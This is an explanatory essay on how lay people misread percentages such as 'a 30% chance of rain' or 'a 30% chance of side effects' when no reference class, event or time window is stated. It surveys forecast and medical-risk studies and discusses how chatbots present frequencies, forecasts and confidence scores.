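# Saying what a probability refers to when AI systems answer lay users

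## What a percentage can be a percentage of

A probability expresses how likely something is, from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%. Weather services, doctors and insurers have long given probabilities to people with no training in statistics, and AI chatbots now do too. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A percentage is always a share of something, but everyday probability statements tend not to say what. Statisticians call this the reference class, which is the set of cases a probability is about, such as "patients who take this drug" or "days with a forecast like this one".

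Suppose someone about to start a new medicine asks a chatbot about it, and the answer includes the sentence "You have a 30% chance of side effects." At least four longer sentences fit that short one:

- Of every 10 patients who take the drug, 3 get side effects.
- Of every 10 doses you take, 3 will give you side effects.
- You will have side effects on 3 days out of 10.
- You will have side effects, and they will be about 30% as bad as they could be.

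A patient would plan differently for each reading of the 30%. If it is a percentage of patients, most people who take the drug will notice no side effects. If it is a percentage of doses, and each dose carries the same risk regardless of the others, someone taking one tablet a day has only an 8% chance of getting through a week without side effects (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). If it is a percentage of days, the patient is nearly certain to have side effects but can't tell when. If it measures severity, everyone gets mild side effects.

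*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) retells the case of a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. Many became anxious. He later told them instead that out of every 10 people to whom he prescribed the drug, three to five had such a problem. Patients seemed more at ease, and he learned only then that many had taken the old wording to mean that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. This anecdote comes from one practice and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how common the mistake is. The misunderstanding went unnoticed because the psychiatrist and his patients agreed on the number and had no reason to ask whether it was a percentage of patients or of encounters.

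The psychiatrist's old sentence gave a single-event probability, which is a probability for one event with no reference class named. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" is another example. His new sentence was a frequency statement, which is a count within a named class, such as "3 of every 10 patients". The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, before considering the details of an individual case. If 10% of people who take a drug get headaches, the base rate for a new patient is 10%, although a history of migraine may raise her own risk.

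### Event, class and time window

A complete probability statement has an event, a class of cases and a time window. The event is what has to happen in a case for it to count, and the time window is the period in which it has to happen. "Of every 10 adults who start this drug, 3 feel sick at least once in the first month" has all three parts. "You have a 30% chance of side effects" has only a vague event, with no class or time window.

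The meaning of the percentage in a rain forecast depends on how the event is defined. Meteorologists call this percentage the probability of precipitation. The US National Weather Service's explanatory page *Precipitation Probability* defines it as the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain, or snow containing as much water, falls at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. If the forecast for a county is "a 40% chance of rain this afternoon", the period is noon to 6 p.m. The forecaster multiplies her certainty that rain will form in or move into the area by the share of the area she expects it to cover. She would get 40% if she were 80% certain of showers over half the county, or 40% certain of rain over all of it.

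Those two afternoons carry the same risk of rain for someone who stays at home, but not for the organiser of a cycling race around the county, who needs to know the chance of rain anywhere on the route. If the route is long enough to meet any shower that forms, that chance is 80% on the first afternoon and 40% on the second.

The Weather Service's definition names an event, a place and a period, but not the class of cases that the percentage is taken from. Gigerenzer and colleagues supply one. They say a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that, when the weather is as it is today, at least a minimum amount of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. They note that meteorologists word their definitions in several ways but score forecasts more consistently, by counting days. The choice of class changes what a listener should expect. If 30% refers to days, tomorrow may stay dry. If it refers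 to hours of the day or parts of the region, as many people in their street survey believed, rain is certain and only its time or place is unknown.

Researchers have drawn the line between event and class in different places. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, distinguished misreading the event from misreading the probability, and concluded from a small study in Oregon that people mainly misread the event. Gigerenzer's group attributed much the same confusion to the missing reference class. Both can be right, because people can get either one wrong. Someone who hears "rain over 30% of the region" has the wrong class, because they are counting areas while the forecaster is counting days. Someone who thinks a shower anywhere in the county makes the forecast come true has the wrong event. Whoever rewords the forecast needs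 to know which mistake to address, because a careful definition of "rain" will not correct the wrong class and mentioning "days like this one" will not correct the wrong event.

The time window is the easiest part to forget, and a different window can change the number by a factor of ten. If a drug each month gives side effects to 3% of the users who have had none so far, about 31% of users will have had them after a year, because only about 69% (0.97^12) will have gone all twelve months without any. "A 3% chance" and "a 31% chance" are both correct for this drug, so a patient who compares it with another drug using percentages that don't state the time window may be comparing a month with a year.

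### A fact about the world or a report on the evidence

Even when the event, class and window are clear, a probability claim can also be about two different sorts of fact. It can describe how things in the world tend to behave or what a body of evidence supports. Smith (2025) calls these the objective and evidential interpretations in *Moral encroachment and group-to-individual inferences*, a philosophical paper on judging individuals by statistics about groups.

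We can tell them apart by asking what would make the claim false. "That bowl will probably break if it's dropped" is naturally a claim about the bowl, and if the bowl turns out to be hardened glass, the speaker was wrong. "This new drug is likely to be effective", from someone who has just analysed a trial, is naturally a claim about the data. If the trial result was a fluke and the drug does nothing, the speaker can still say that the data made this likely. Many sentences allow both readings. "The coin is 50% likely to land heads" can mean that the coin is fair, in which case a hidden bias makes it false. It can also mean that the speaker has no more reason to expect heads than tails, which can be true even if the coin has a hidden bias.

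Smith's example of a barrel of coins shows that a probability based on someone's evidence can differ from the chance of the event itself. Half the coins are fair and half have heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it. The probability of heads is 75%, which is half of 50% plus half of 100%, but no coin in the barrel lands heads 75% of the time. The figure is therefore correct as a report on her evidence but false as a claim about the coin in her hand, whichever kind she drew. It is also correct as a frequency if it refers to draws from the barrel rather than flips of this one coin.

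Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, imagines that three to five of every ten patients have a bodily mechanism through which Prozac always causes a side effect, while the rest have no such mechanism. Three to five of every ten patients who take Prozac will then get the side effect, but no individual patient has a 30–50% tendency to get it, since each is either sure to get it or sure not to. A doctor who cannot tell which patients have the mechanism may still be 30–50% confident that any one of them will get the side effect.

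Philosophers usually distinguish more than two meanings of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident someone is in it, and a physical feature of the world. The first two can be grouped together when designing an answer, because new evidence can change both while the world stays the same. A frequency belongs with the third, since it is also a fact about the world. It differs from a physical tendency (a fair coin can land heads in nine of ten tosses), but people ordinarily learn about a tendency by counting cases.

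Credence and calibration also belong with the evidential reading. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, held by a person or attributed to a model, as in "I am 90% sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara." Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and results, so that claims given 70% turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Vranas gives the example of a poorly calibrated person who is 90% confident in each of a series of answers but gets only 70% right.

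Credences are also the basis of an objection to this concern with reference classes. Gigerenzer had used the Prozac story in an earlier paper to argue that statements about single events are problematic because they specify no class. Vranas replies that this holds only if "probability" means frequency. "I am 30–50% confident that you will develop a sexual problem" is about one patient, makes sense, and needs no class. This seems correct as a point about meaning, but Vranas grants that the story shows a practical problem of miscommunication, and an answer to a lay user has to solve that problem. Checking the credence also requires a class, because a single outcome cannot show whether 30% was a good figure. The checker has to gather a set of similar predictions, and the result depends on the set. Vranas reports Gigerenzer's remark that a surgeon who is calibrated over all her patients will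 in general be overconfident about some groups and underconfident about others.

### How speaker and listener part ways

A speaker usually knows what she has counted. A doctor looking at a table of trial results uses "30%" as shorthand for what happened to the patients in it. The listener has to infer which group the percentage refers to from the sentence and his own situation. The topic of conversation also affects the interpretation. Smith suggests that talk about people invites the objective interpretation, because it draws attention to their characteristics, while talk about data invites the evidential one. So a doctor who means "the studies I know point to about 30%" may well leave her patient thinking that something about his body makes it 30%.

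The wording of a probability gives some clues to what it refers to. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) compares statements like "I am 80% sure that Aaron will finish the project on time" and "there is an 80% chance that Aaron will finish the project on time". The first suggests that the speaker has pictured Aaron doing the work, and the second that the speaker has thought about how often he finishes on time. In one experiment, students read pairs of such statements and matched them to descriptions of the speaker's reasoning. The 105 students in the main analysis made an average of 7.78 out of 10 matches in the predicted direction, where guessing would give 5. So people do notice a difference, but these students saw both wordings side by side, and a chatbot user normally sees only one.

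A firmer method is to add the missing "given" phrase. Smith points out that "given the nature of the coin" forces the objective reading and "given my evidence" forces the evidential one. Experts don't always do this. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that in 2002 the Dutch weather service's website told readers that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but then explained the percentages in a table running from "almost nowhere" to "almost all the regions". A reader could conclude that the number measured the forecaster's certainty, the size of the area that would get rain, or both.

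### Why chatbots make the problem sharper

A printed forecast or leaflet covers one subject, so its publisher can choose the reference class once for all readers. The European Medicines Agency's template for medicine leaflets recommends fixed phrases for side effects, such as "may affect up to 1 in 10 people" for a "common" one and "up to 1 in 100 people" for an "uncommon" one. The word "people" makes clear that the figure counts people rather than doses or days, and that it doesn't measure severity. The phrases are still incomplete because they give no time period, but a patient who has learned what they mean in one leaflet can understand them in the next.

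Chatbots have no convention for what a percentage refers to, and they could not easily borrow one, because users can ask about anything. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret probability words, gives examples of typical questions: whether a treatment will work, whether an investment is risky, and whether a news article is trustworthy. For the treatment, the obvious group to take a percentage of is patients who had it. For the investment, the group might be similar companies or past years of the same market. The article is already either reliable or not, so a percentage has to be either a degree of belief or a frequency in some group the user would have to guess, such as earlier articles from the same outlet. A user can ask all three questions in one sitting and get percentages in the same format, although they may refer to different things.

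Some chatbot interfaces also show a percentage for the model's stated confidence, which is the probability it gives that its own answer is correct. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed people mock chatbot answers about a medicine's side effects, with "85%" or "30%" underneath as a confidence score. Some people took the figure for the chance that the answer was right, and others took it for the share of the answer that was accurate. If the answer also gives a 30% risk of side effects, the user sees two percentages on one screen, one about patients and one about the answer.

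## What people think a chance of rain or a side effect means

Much of the evidence on how people fill in a missing reference class comes from rain forecasts. Rain is a convenient subject because most people have heard "a 30% chance of rain", and researchers can compare their answers with an official definition. There is far less evidence from medicine. Gigerenzer and Galesic (2012) could find only one earlier study of the problem in the medical risk literature for *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, a short article for doctors.

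### Rain here or rain somewhere

In May 1979, Murphy and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students who had replied to an advertisement in the campus newspaper. The respondents had to choose the meaning of a 30% precipitation forecast from four answers, which in short were:

| Answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Rain will fall during 30% of the forecast period | 3% |
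| At any one point, such as your house, there is a 30% chance of rain | 39% |
| There is a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area | 56% |
| If rain falls, it will fall on 30% of the area | 3% |

The National Weather Service defines its percentage as the chance of precipitation at any given point in the forecast area, so the 39% who chose that answer were right. Murphy's group concluded that most respondents had misunderstood the event (rain here or rain anywhere) but had little trouble with the number itself. Respondents did no better when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", with no number. Only 28% chose the answer about a particular point, although the difference from 39% was not statistically significant.

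The evidence that people understood the number is weaker than it looks. In one question, 90% of respondents correctly said what an 80% forecast means, but for half of them the correct answer was "There is an 80% chance of precipitation." Someone can choose that answer without knowing what it is 80% of. The two popular answers in the table also repeat "a 30% chance" without explaining it. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, 44 of 76 people restated the number, for example as "3 in 10", and only 18 described a frequency, such as rain on 30 of 100 days like these. The questionnaire was therefore poor at detecting disagreement about the reference class, though it was good at detecting disagreement about where the rain has to fall.

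Whether people take a chance of rain to refer to a particular point or the whole area may depend on who is asked. In a trial run with 236 people in other American towns, 51% chose a particular point and 43% chose the whole area, whereas in Eugene more people chose the whole area.

### Days, hours or parts of the region

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The choices were that it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, that it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or that it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. The researchers counted the last answer as correct. They chose cities where the local media had been giving rain probabilities for different lengths of time.

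| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the media | Most popular reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 | days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 | time |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s | time |
| Milan | 203 | only on the internet | time |
| Athens | 108 | none | time |

About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose the days reading, compared with between a fifth and a third in the European cities. The European respondents picked it as the least appropriate of the three readings more often than either of the others. One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

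Gigerenzer's group found little sign that people learn the meaning from years of hearing forecasts, though it had expected them to. Apart from New York, cities where people had heard such forecasts for longer did no better. The share of a person's life spent with these forecasts had a correlation of only 0.2 with choosing the days reading, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in answers. It was unrelated to choosing the time reading. One reason may be that the media seldom explain the number. The newspaper *Berliner Morgenpost* printed the probability of rain on a picture of a dial every day without ever explaining what it meant.

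When people had to explain the forecast in their own words, some answers matched none of the three choices. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. One woman in Berlin pictured 100 clouds in the sky, 30 of them black, and a woman in Amsterdam said the percentage was about the amount of rain. A young woman in Athens came close to the days reading by imagining 100 lives, with rain tomorrow in 30 of them. Many others felt they knew what the forecast meant but couldn't explain it.

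New York's two-thirds looks high beside other American results. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2018) reports that Morss and colleagues (2008) asked the US public two multiple-choice questions about a 60% chance of rain. The days reading was chosen by 29% in one question and 19% in the other, and only 7% chose it both times. The options differed slightly between the questions, and wording alone can lower such scores. In a later US survey of 1,337 people by Juanchich and Sirota, about 3 in 10 chose the time reading and 2 in 10 chose the region reading.

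Susan Joslyn, a psychologist, and her colleagues used a method that avoids the awkward phrase "days like tomorrow". They showed students a forecast and asked how much of the time and over what area it would rain. The correct answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast". According to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), which summarises three experiments with more than 450 students, 43% got both questions right in the first experiment and 52% in the third. About half of the students therefore failed to notice that the forecast gives no duration or area, even though they did not have to choose between definitions.

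The best sample comes from *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020), which reports interviews with 1,004 people chosen to represent the German population. Offered much the same three choices as in the five-city survey, 23% chose days, the correct answer, and 47% chose region. Few people chose days in Berlin in 2002 either, but the most common mistake then was time. The samples and the exact wording differ too much to show whether Germans changed their minds, but designers should not assume that the same misreading will always be the most common.

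### Four readings of a side effect

The psychiatrist in Section 1 drew only on his own practice, where patients took a "30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem" to mean a share of their own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and Galesic presented the same phrase to 190 adults in Berlin. They described the drug as a popular one for depression (the psychiatrist had prescribed fluoxetine, sold as Prozac) and gave impotence and loss of sexual interest as examples of sexual problems. They also measured numeracy, or skill with numbers, with a 12-question test and split the whole sample at the median score.

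| What the phrase means | Aged 18–35, low numeracy (43 people) | Aged 18–35, high numeracy (74) | Aged 60–77, low numeracy (52) | Aged 60–77, high numeracy (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% of patients will have sexual problems | 65% | 78% | 33% | 38% |
| Patients will have a problem in 30–50% of their encounters | 9% | 8% | 33% | 33% |
| Patients will find sex 30–50% less enjoyable | 12% | 6% | 21% | 10% |
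| Something else | 14% | 8% | 13% | 19% |

Across both levels of numeracy, about 74% of the younger adults understood the number as a share of patients, but only 34% of the older ones did. A third of the older group made the same mistake as the psychiatrist's patients. This matters for medical answers because older people tend to take more medicines.

Gigerenzer and Galesic say that numeracy made almost no difference. The table broadly supports them when people are compared within the same age group. The gap between high and low scorers on numeracy is 5 points among the older adults and 13 among the younger ones. With groups this small, either gap could be chance, but there could also be a real, modest effect. When the age groups are combined, numeracy looks far more important, with 69% of the high scorers correct and 47% of the low scorers. That is mainly because most of the older people,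 who were correct less often, were in the low-scoring half. Gigerenzer and Galesic don't explain the age gap.

One possible reason the misreading puts people off the drug is that it makes the side effect seem certain. A patient who believes that the drug will spoil 30–50% of his own sexual encounters can't hope to escape the problem, as he could if he heard that three to five of every ten patients have it.

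### What forecasters mean by the number

These answers are hard to call mistakes because experts don't all agree on the correct one. The National Weather Service's rule partly supports a reading that surveys mark as wrong, that the percentage refers to how much of the area will get rain. The rule multiplies confidence by coverage, so a forecaster who is 50% confident of rain and expects it to cover 60% of the county forecasts a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

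Suppose that she makes this forecast on ten afternoons and that both her figures are right. Rain comes on five of the afternoons and wets 60% of the county each time, with every place equally likely to be in the wet part. We can then check each reading:

- A given house gets rain on 3 of the 10 afternoons, so the days reading is correct for someone at home.
- Rain falls somewhere in the county on 5 of the 10 afternoons, so anyone who takes 30% for the chance of rain anywhere underestimates that chance.
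- The average share of the county that gets wet is 30%, but on any one afternoon the share is either 60% or zero.

The region reading is therefore correct about the average of many forecasts and wrong about tomorrow. Schaefer and Livingston (1988), writing for the Weather Service in *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?*, prove that the link between the percentage and the average area holds in general. They imagine N rain gauges spread over the area and let Rᵢ equal 1 if gauge i records rain and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of rain at gauge i is then the expected value of Rᵢ, written E[Rᵢ], and the published percentage is the average of these chances:

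PoP = (1/N) Σ E[Rᵢ]

The share of the area that gets wet is (1/N) Σ Rᵢ. Its expected value is (1/N) Σ E[Rᵢ], which is the average probability of rain across the N points. Schaefer and Livingston imagine a colleague objecting that a 20% forecast surely doesn't say that 20% of the area will get rain. They answer that "this is exactly what it is saying", provided that we are talking about expected coverage. The Weather Service's public explainer says that 40% does not mean rain over 40% of the area. The two statements are compatible because the explainer is about a single afternoon, but someone who read only one of them would understand the forecast differently from someone who read only the other.

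Reading a 30% chance of rain tomorrow as rain over 30% of the area is correct in one situation. If the forecaster is certain that showers will break out and expects them to cover 30% of the county, she also forecasts 30%. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, describes viral TikTok videos that treated this special case as the general rule, claiming that 30% always means certain rain over 30% of the area.

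The averaging can also mislead people. Schaefer and Livingston give the example of three places with rain chances of 10%, 30% and 50%, which a forecaster can average to 30% for the whole area. Someone who lives where the chance is 50% then hears "30%".

Experts have disagreed about the definition for decades. Schaefer and Livingston quote a mathematician who asked colleagues in probability and statistics in 1968 what the official percentages meant, and was often told "Nothing." He found no consensus in a small sample of atmospheric scientists either. A distinguished weather researcher told him that the number was the chance of rain somewhere in the area, an answer that Murphy's group later marked as wrong. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed 689 Weather Service forecasters and concluded that they too showed some confusion. About half said they were affected by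 their impression of how the public read the forecasts. Some of them moved their numbers closer to a plain yes or no, and others moved them closer to the base rate for the local climate.

More recent surveys have not found agreement among weather professionals. In *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, Williams, Phan and colleagues (2015) asked more than 155 meteorologists and broadcasters to define "probability of precipitation". The respondents gave varied definitions, with high confidence. Only 8% thought the profession used the term consistently, while 43% saw little or no consistency. In Germany, Fleischhut and colleagues surveyed 144 trained employees of the national weather service, of whom 77% chose the days reading and 21% chose the region reading. An expert at the Dutch weather service told Gigerenzer's group that his colleagues had found "striking" confusion when they asked people,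 including meteorologists, about the forecasts.

Part of the reason is that weather services don't all calculate the number the same way. Juanchich and Sirota describe a method in which forecasters run many computer simulations of the coming weather and count those with at least 1 mm of rain anywhere in the forecast area. Under that method, the answer that 56% chose in Eugene is correct. Gigerenzer's group praised a website for the Italian town of Sirmione for trying to explain the forecast, and that explanation also defined a 70% probability as 7 chances in 10 of rain somewhere in the region. So anyone who passes on a rain forecast has to find out how its publisher defines the number before explaining it.

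### Three explanations of the misreadings

Murphy's group attributed the misunderstanding to an undefined event, and Gigerenzer's group attributed it to a missing reference class. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, offer a different explanation, which they call the deterministic construal error. People who make this error mistake a statement of uncertainty for a statement of a definite quantity. For example, they read a 30% chance of rain as a forecast that it will rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region.

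Joslyn and Savelli first noticed the error in an experiment on temperature forecasts. They drew a bracket around the expected temperature to show the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Despite a clear key, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. Blurred ends, broken lines and a more prominent key made almost no difference. When the researchers gave the same information in text alone, 94% of participants identified the high and low correctly. Joslyn and Savelli think that a single outcome is easier to keep in mind than several with different likelihoods, and that people switch to the easier reading before they realize they have a choice.

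The failure to define the event explains the Eugene result well, because most people there knew that it might not rain and disagreed only about where the rain had to fall. It explains the answers to the side-effect question in Berlin much less well. Gigerenzer and Galesic gave examples of what counted as a sexual problem, and people still disagreed about whether to count patients or encounters. A better definition of the problem might have helped those who thought it meant less enjoyment, but not those who were counting encounters.

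A missing reference class can explain more of the answers, including those about hours, regions, meteorologists and sexual encounters. But this explanation doesn't predict which class people will choose, so almost any answer could be described afterwards as another class they supplied.

Joslyn and Savelli's explanation predicts that people will prefer readings in which something is certain to happen. The two most common misreadings of a chance of rain listed by Juanchich and Sirota fit this prediction, because they treat the percentage as the share of the time or region that will get rain, which makes rain certain. Answers to the drug question also fit. About half of the older Berliners and a sixth of the younger ones thought the percentage measured encounters or lost enjoyment, and under either reading the drug affects every patient. The belief that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expect rain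 does not fit, because people who hold it have the wrong reference class but still think it may stay dry.

The Eugene results don't fit either, although Joslyn and Savelli cite them as support. Only 3% of the respondents there said it would rain 30% of the time. The answer about 30% of the area began with "if", so even the people who chose it weren't saying rain was certain. The other 95% chose answers in which it might not rain at all. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest the difference from their own survey may come from the use of students, or from the longer and more careful wording of the two popular answers.

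The five-city survey doesn't show whether people's mistakes came from a missing class or a deterministic error, because both of its wrong answers involve the wrong class and certain rain. In Joslyn's student experiments, adding the chance of no rain to the forecast made mistakes less likely, even though the addition named no class. We would expect this if some people had overlooked that it might stay dry.

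The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. The sentence omits what the probability refers to, so people choose a meaning that is easy to picture and answers the question they had in mind. Many want to know when and where it will rain. In Eugene, only about a third of respondents said the chance of rain at a particular point would be the most useful forecast to them. Confusing the chance of rain at one point with the chance of rain anywhere in the area is a separate mistake.

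### When the misreading matters

These different readings may make little practical difference. Gigerenzer's group asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on a one-hour errand. The average was 55.9% for those who had chosen the days reading, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. People who chose time or region, and so thought rain was certain, were slightly more cautious, as one would expect. The gap between days and region is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and between days and time about a tenth.

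An errand is a poor test, however, because the readings lead to nearly the same decision. If it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow, in 30% of the region or for 30% of the day, someone who spends a short time in one place has roughly a 30% chance of getting wet in each case. The readings have different implications for someone who is outside all day, is responsible for a large area, or needs to know whether it will rain at all. A camper who spends all 24 hours outdoors is certain to get seven or eight hours of rain if the 30% refers to time, but will probably stay dry if it refers to days.

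Juanchich and Sirota give the example of a farmer deciding when to harvest. If she takes a 20% chance of rain to mean that some rain is certain, she may put off the harvest and lose part of the crop, although four out of five such days would be dry. The University of Washington similarly argues that people who believe bad weather is certain may pay too readily for precautions such as closing schools and clearing roads before a storm. These consequences are hypothetical, since none of the surveys followed farmers or school officials to see whether they lost money.

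A misreading can also reduce trust in the forecaster. Fleischhut and colleagues point out that someone who expects rain over 30% of the region will see a false alarm whenever the whole region stays dry. For the forecast that combined 50% confidence with 60% coverage, that would happen half the time. The other half, rain would fall on twice the area this person expected. The forecast would therefore always seem wrong to them, even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated.

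Misreading a medical probability can change how large a risk seems far more than in any of the rain examples. Gigerenzer and Galesic cite a Mayo Clinic web page which told parents that children on antidepressants had about a 4% chance of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a sugar pill. A parent could take this to mean 4% of children, 4% of the child's time, or 4% of the pills. They also cite a statement by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that condoms are "85-98% effective at preventing pregnancy". If this means that 2–15% of women who rely on condoms get pregnant within a year, the lowest risk is 2 in 100 per year. A woman who has sex 100 times a year and takes the 2% as the risk each time will think her chance of getting pregnant that year is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Other websites avoid the problem by giving the number of women out of 100 who will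 have an unplanned pregnancy in their first year of using a method.

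## Deciding whether the number describes the world or the answer

Anyone designing an answer with a percentage in it first has to decide what kind of number it is. A chatbot can quote a frequency from data, forecast a single event, or give its stated confidence that what it has written is correct. Suppose a user sends a photo of a mole and asks whether it is harmless. With invented figures, the answer could include any of these:

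| Kind of number | What the chatbot could write | Cases behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency from data | "Of every 100 moles like this that one clinic removed, 5 were melanoma." | Moles in the clinic's records |
| Forecast | "There is a 5% chance that next week's biopsy will find melanoma." | Other events to which the chatbot gave a 5% chance |
| Stated confidence | "This mole is harmless. Confidence: 85%." | Other answers that the chatbot marked 85% |

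The frequency describes the world. The forecast is also about an event in the world, but it depends on what the forecaster knows. The stated confidence describes the answer. One way to tell the three apart is to imagine a weaker model answering the same question. The frequency should stay the same, because the clinic's records would not change. The forecast might change, and the stated confidence should fall.

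Confusing the two kinds of number can frighten people. If the answer is "See a doctor about this mole this week. Confidence: 85%", a worried user could read the figure as an 85% chance of cancer, when it is only the system's confidence that the advice is right. If the answer quotes the clinic's 5 in 100, the 85% is the system's confidence that the clinic's figure is correct. A forecast and a confidence score are the same only when the answer is itself a prediction. For example, being 95% confident that the biopsy will find no melanoma means giving melanoma a 5% chance.

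Researchers who test models sometimes collect both numbers. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. For each match, a model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and a separate confidence score from 0 to 1. The researchers did not treat this score as the probability that the predicted result was correct. A model could give the home team a 40% chance and still be very confident that 40% was about right.

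Some evidence suggests that lay people can use two kinds of uncertainty together. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) showed people a forecast of night-time temperatures as a plot of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. Some conditions also described the forecaster's confidence as low, medium or high. People were more cautious when the dots were more spread out and when the forecaster was less confident. Because the confidence was given in words, people didn't have to tell two percentages apart. A chatbot could likewise give the risk of melanoma as a number and its confidence in words.

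### How users read a confidence score

Warren and colleagues studied confidence scores through interviews with 8 people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151, all of them regular users of AI in the United States. The interviewees were aged 16 to 29. Besides the two readings of "85%" mentioned in Section 1 (the chance that the answer is correct and the share of it that is accurate), they gave at least two more:

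- The answer matches its sources to that degree. One interviewee took the score to mean "100% accurate to what the source said", which is no help if the source is wrong.
- The system has already checked the answer. "You double-checked, you verified," said another, who concluded that she wouldn't need to.

Several people moved from one meaning to another during an interview. Which meaning they have in mind affects what they do next, because someone who thinks 15% of the answer is wrong will look for the errors, while someone who thinks the system has checked everything has no reason to. Eight interviews can show that these readings exist but not how common they are. Neither the survey nor the experiment included a question about what a score meant.

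In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipe ideas. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People were more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources.

In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. It came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

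Answers marked as high confidence had an average rating of 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correct answers were rated higher than incorrect ones by almost exactly the same margin, so the marking affected people's judgement about as much as correctness did. People don't seem to have taken the low scores literally. Someone who believed that an answer had a 30% chance of being right would be unlikely to rate it above the middle of the scale, but low-confidence answers averaged well above it. The effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between percentages and the other formats.

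Users trusted labels and source icons slightly more than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages, so a designer who relied only on stated preferences would have chosen the format users trusted least.

These effects of format lasted only until the next screen, where participants learned whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of indicator made no significant difference to trust or to the overall impression of the chatbot, and trust was almost two standard deviations higher in correct answers than in wrong ones.

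Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors harshly, so cautious scores may be safer. But people had trusted high-confidence answers slightly more to begin with, so part of the larger fall may be the loss of that extra trust.

In ordinary use, nobody reveals the correct answer a few minutes later. The first impression could last much longer, or users could learn over time to ignore the score. The experiment can't show which would happen, because participants saw only one screenshot and had no decision to make.

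### Where the model's number comes from

Even a user who knows that 85% is meant as the chance of a correct answer can't tell how the chatbot produced it. The three common methods measure different things.

The first method uses token probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and scale them so that they add up to 1. If the unscaled probabilities are 0.36, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, the model's confidence in A is 0.36 divided by their sum, 0.80, or 45%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this method for two models. For short answers to trivia questions, they asked a third model whether its own answer was true or false and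 took the probability of "true", scaled so that the probabilities of "true" and "false" added up to 1.

A token probability measures how likely a model is to use a particular wording, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. If a model describing a mole gives "harmless" a probability of 60% and "benign" 30%, neither figure is its confidence that the mole is not cancer. Someone has to decide which answers make the same claim before adding up their probabilities. This method also requires access to the token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models.

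A second method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. If 8 of 10 attempts say that the mole is harmless, the score is 80%. This score is a frequency, but its reference class is the model's attempts at one question, so it shows how consistent the model is. A model that has learned something false may repeat it in all 10 attempts and score 100%.

The third method is to ask the model to write a number, such as "Confidence: 85%". This works with any chatbot, but the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that such numbers may partly reflect the prompt's wording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the written number and the token probability as separate measurements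 and does not assume they are equal.

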